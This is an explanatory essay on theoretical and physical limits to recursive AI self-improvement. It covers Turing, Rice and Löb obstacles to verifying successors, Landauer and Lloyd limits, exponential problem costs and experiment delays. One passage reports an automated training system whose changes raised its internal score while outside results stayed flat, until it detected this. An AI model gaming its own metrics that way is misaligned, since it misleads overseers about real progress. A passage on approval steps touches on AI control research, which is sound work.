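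Zenil and colleagues describe large exceptions to their result. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve because the rules determine who wins. A proof checker can reject a false proof however confident the model is, and timing a rewritten program shows whether it runs faster. Almost none of the training material in these cases needs to come from people. The theorem therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which is likely the source of much of the recent progress.

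Zenil and colleagues think the harder case is a system that also has to improve its own standards. A scientist studying something unfamiliar has to decide what to measure and which results to distrust, and no fixed score settles those choices. The paper's subtitle claims more than the mathematics supports. It says the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but they define this broadly enough to include a neural network that builds and tests programs or equations. They accept that the leading AI companies have already moved in that direction.

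### What rewriting cannot compute

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A program can't get around this limit by rewriting itself, because an ordinary program could simulate the first version and each rewrite that follows. Anything the thousandth version can compute was therefore computable from the start.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents that can consult outside resources. An agent may design its own successors, and keep improving how it designs them, without expanding the class of problems it can solve. An unchanged program could enter a higher class if someone connected it to a source of answers it could not compute. Chen and colleagues conclude that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims, and that internal revision supports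 only the first.

These classes are extremely broad, though. Given unlimited memory and time, a 1980s home computer is in the same class as a modern data centre. According to the paper, the result leaves open how much AI research can be automated and how fast machines can improve in practice.

Yampolskiy gives an argument that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of a method for solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this kind of reasoning to saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The argument is correct if time is unlimited, but if a program needs a thousand years to solve a problem and its successor needs a minute, the successor is a real improvement in practice.

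Self-modification can also remove some limits. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) argues that an agent's fixed parts cap its eventual performance, and that making them changeable can only raise the cap, because the agent could always restore the old settings. The paper acknowledges that learning might go wrong along the way. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' craftsman, who can improve his workshop but not his hands, would have a higher limit if he could improve both.

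### No general test for a better successor

No program can correctly decide in every case which changes to itself are worth keeping. Suppose a tester could always decide whether a proposed successor was better than the current system, and that we already have one better successor, $B$. Take any other program, $H$, and build a new successor that runs $H$ first and then, if $H$ finishes, behaves like $B$. If $H$ never finishes, the new successor never does anything else. If we ignore the delay, the new successor is better than the current system if and only if $H$ finishes, so the tester could be used to decide whether any program finishes. Turing showed that no program can do that, so the tester can't exist.

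This is a case of Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Majumdar uses the same kind of argument to argue that no procedure, including one that an agent runs on itself, can certify every generally intelligent agent and reject all others. He concludes that self-improvement schemes that rely on such certificates are "ill-posed". He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent lose its general intelligence by his definition, so a certificate that was correct for one mix might not apply to the next.

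The theorem assumes a tester that handles every possible program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Real testers can relax these requirements. A tester can run the successor on a thousand tasks, with a time limit of an hour each, and count the correct answers. It can also reject any change that it can't confirm is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does when it can't find a proof. Such a machine will miss some improvements but can still make others.

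### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it is evaluating a successor with the same axioms and rule but a faster processor. The successor will find proofs that the first machine has not found. To establish in advance that everything the successor would do is safe, the first machine therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the axioms prove safe is in fact safe.

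The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. Write $\Box P$ for "the axioms prove $P$". For any consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if the axioms prove } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then they prove } P$$

The machine can therefore prove "if my axioms prove this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe. It could prove this for every action only if it could also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

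A machine that could trust all its own proofs could prove that its axioms never lead to $0 = 1$, which means that they are consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a consistent machine of this kind cannot trust all its own proofs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The machine could trust a successor with weaker axioms, because strong axioms can prove that weaker ones are reliable. But that successor could only trust a machine with weaker axioms still. If the first machine's axioms were strong enough for only a hundred such steps, the line would end after a hundred successors.

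Yampolskiy describes a related difficulty, the procrastination paradox. If a machine can show that making a useful change tomorrow is as good as making it today, it has no reason to make it today. Tomorrow it can reason the same way, so it may never make the change.

The obstacle applies only to a machine that requires proof that its successors will always be right. People improve things without such proof. A company promotes an engineer because of her record, and a laboratory replaces a model after testing the new one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that working self-improving systems generally rely on tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

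Testing changes, unlike proving them safe, leaves a risk of approving harmful ones. If each approved change has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred is harmful. Yampolskiy compares such errors to mutations that build up over generations.

But a system can sometimes catch its own errors. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of training a 30-billion-weight model for several weeks without human involvement. Midway through, its changes kept raising its internal score to new highs, but results on an outside measure stayed the same. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a change. It placed eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. The system corrected itself without a proof, but it relied on an outside measure to do so.

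### Energy, speed and matter

Physical limits apply whatever program a machine runs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's $E = mc^2$ with quantum mechanics to derive a maximum speed of $mc^2/h$ bits a second for a computer of mass $m$, where $h$ is Planck's constant. In 2000, Lloyd derived a similar limit of $4mc^2/h$ elementary operations a second from a theorem about how quickly a quantum system can change from one distinguishable state to another.

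For comparison, Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, does about $2 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second on about 1,000 watts, or $5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. The table assumes a kilogram of hardware for each chip. It gives ranges because one arithmetic operation may involve from one to about a thousand elementary steps or erased bits, depending on the design and how one counts.

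| Limit | Value | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, energy per erased bit at room temperature | $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules | 17–27 |
| Bremermann, bits a second per kilogram | $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ | 106–116 |
| Lloyd, operations a second per kilogram | $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ | 108–118 |

If energy efficiency doubled every two years, ordinary computers would reach Landauer's limit in about 35 to 55 years. If speed per kilogram doubled every 20 months, computers would reach Lloyd's limit in less than two centuries. Nobody knows how to build a computer that operates at Lloyd's limit. All of its mass would have to take part in the computation as energy, at more than 500 million degrees.

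Landauer's limit is closer but has more ways round it. It applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it could use much less energy, but nobody has built a practical one. The limit is also lower for a colder computer, but on Earth the refrigerator uses up the energy saved.

A machine could also use more matter. A computer with the mass of the Earth would allow about 82 more doublings than a one-kilogram computer. But a machine can't spread faster than light, so the volume within its reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so no machine could grow exponentially forever just by gathering more matter.

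*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses limits on power, cooling and data transfer to bound a system's rate of improvement. If ability can rise by no more than a fixed amount each day, it can't become infinite on any date, though it could rise forever. But the bound also requires a limit on how much ability each operation can add, and physics alone does not establish that limit.

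This measure of ability cannot reach infinity, because it tracks how far a model's errors have fallen towards a minimum that no model can beat. If the errors start at eight times the minimum, the score can rise by at most $\ln 8$, or about 2.1.

### Problems whose cost grows exponentially

Even a vast increase in computing power may achieve little if a problem's difficulty grows fast enough. Finzi and colleagues hid some cells in a row of 32 on-off cells from a language model and trained it to predict the row's state four steps later. The compute needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model had to check every possible combination of their states. Ten hidden cells have 1,024 combinations and eleven have 2,048, so doubling the compute lets the model handle only one more hidden cell.

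With problems of this kind, all 118 doublings up to Lloyd's limit would add only 118 steps. For example, a common form of encryption uses 256-bit keys. A one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit that tried one key per operation would take on average about $3 \times 10^{18}$ years to find the right one, more than 200 million times the age of the universe.

This calculation assumes that no method is faster than trying every key. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about $2^{128}$ steps, which would take less than a trillionth of a second at Lloyd's speed. A better method can therefore help far more than faster hardware. For most hard problems, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, which is the subject of the P ≠ NP question.

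The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 rule out a fast exact method for computing the permanent of a matrix, at least among methods that use only additions and multiplications. But since the early 2000s, computer scientists have had a fast method for approximating the permanent when the matrix has no negative entries.

Yampolskiy argues that if some problems are hard in this sense, people and machines will only solve them approximately, and better approximations must come from more hardware instead of more intelligence. The claim about hardware is doubtful, since people have often found better approximation methods without better hardware. Theorems about hard problems also concern the worst cases, while engineers mostly need good answers to typical ones.

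### Experiments that take time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, measures how much intelligence speeds up research, using simulated agents that test one hypothesis at a time. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability $\beta$ and otherwise picks one at random. If a share $r$ of the hypotheses is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

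$$\beta + (1 - \beta)r$$

If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, an ordinary agent with $\beta = 0.1$ picks a useful one 19% of the time. A perfect chooser always does, so it is about five times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises to at most ten times. In the simulations, raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 1 made agents only 2–12% faster.

Luuk then compared a digital world, where each test takes one unit of time, with a physical world, where each takes 100. To make every available discovery, the perfect chooser needed 9.4 units in the digital world and 902 in the physical one. Requiring approval for some steps also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital world, a very capable agent was 77 times as fast as one that chose almost at random, but only 18 times as fast when ten of the steps needed approval.

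The gap between the two worlds comes largely from the simulation fixing how long each test takes. A clever researcher may find an early sign that a drug works, replace some tests with calculations or run a hundred tests at once. Luuk's agents can do none of this. But if each of ten experiments takes five years and depends on the result of the one before, the series takes fifty years however intelligent the researcher is.

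The limit therefore slows discovery but does not restrict how much anyone can eventually discover. It is weakest in software, where self-improvement is most likely to start, because a program can test many changes in seconds. Large AI training runs take longer, and the supply of chips limits them.

### How far people are below the limits

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, each operation uses about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ joules. That makes the brain about 25 times as efficient as the B200. But a computer at Landauer's limit would be about 7,000 times as efficient as the brain, even if it erased a thousand bits per operation.

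A data centre using a gigawatt for computing could match the raw operations of about two million brains with today's chips, and about 350 billion at that limit. Neither figure measures how intelligent the data centre would be. Seventeen more doublings of compute would multiply an ability by more than 100,000 if it grows in proportion to compute, but would add only 17 small steps if each step needs twice the compute of the last.

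A finite machine with a finite supply of energy can't perform infinitely many operations in a finite time. Whether a machine could keep improving forever depends partly on cosmology. The expansion of the universe appears to be accelerating, which would put all but a finite amount of matter permanently out of reach.
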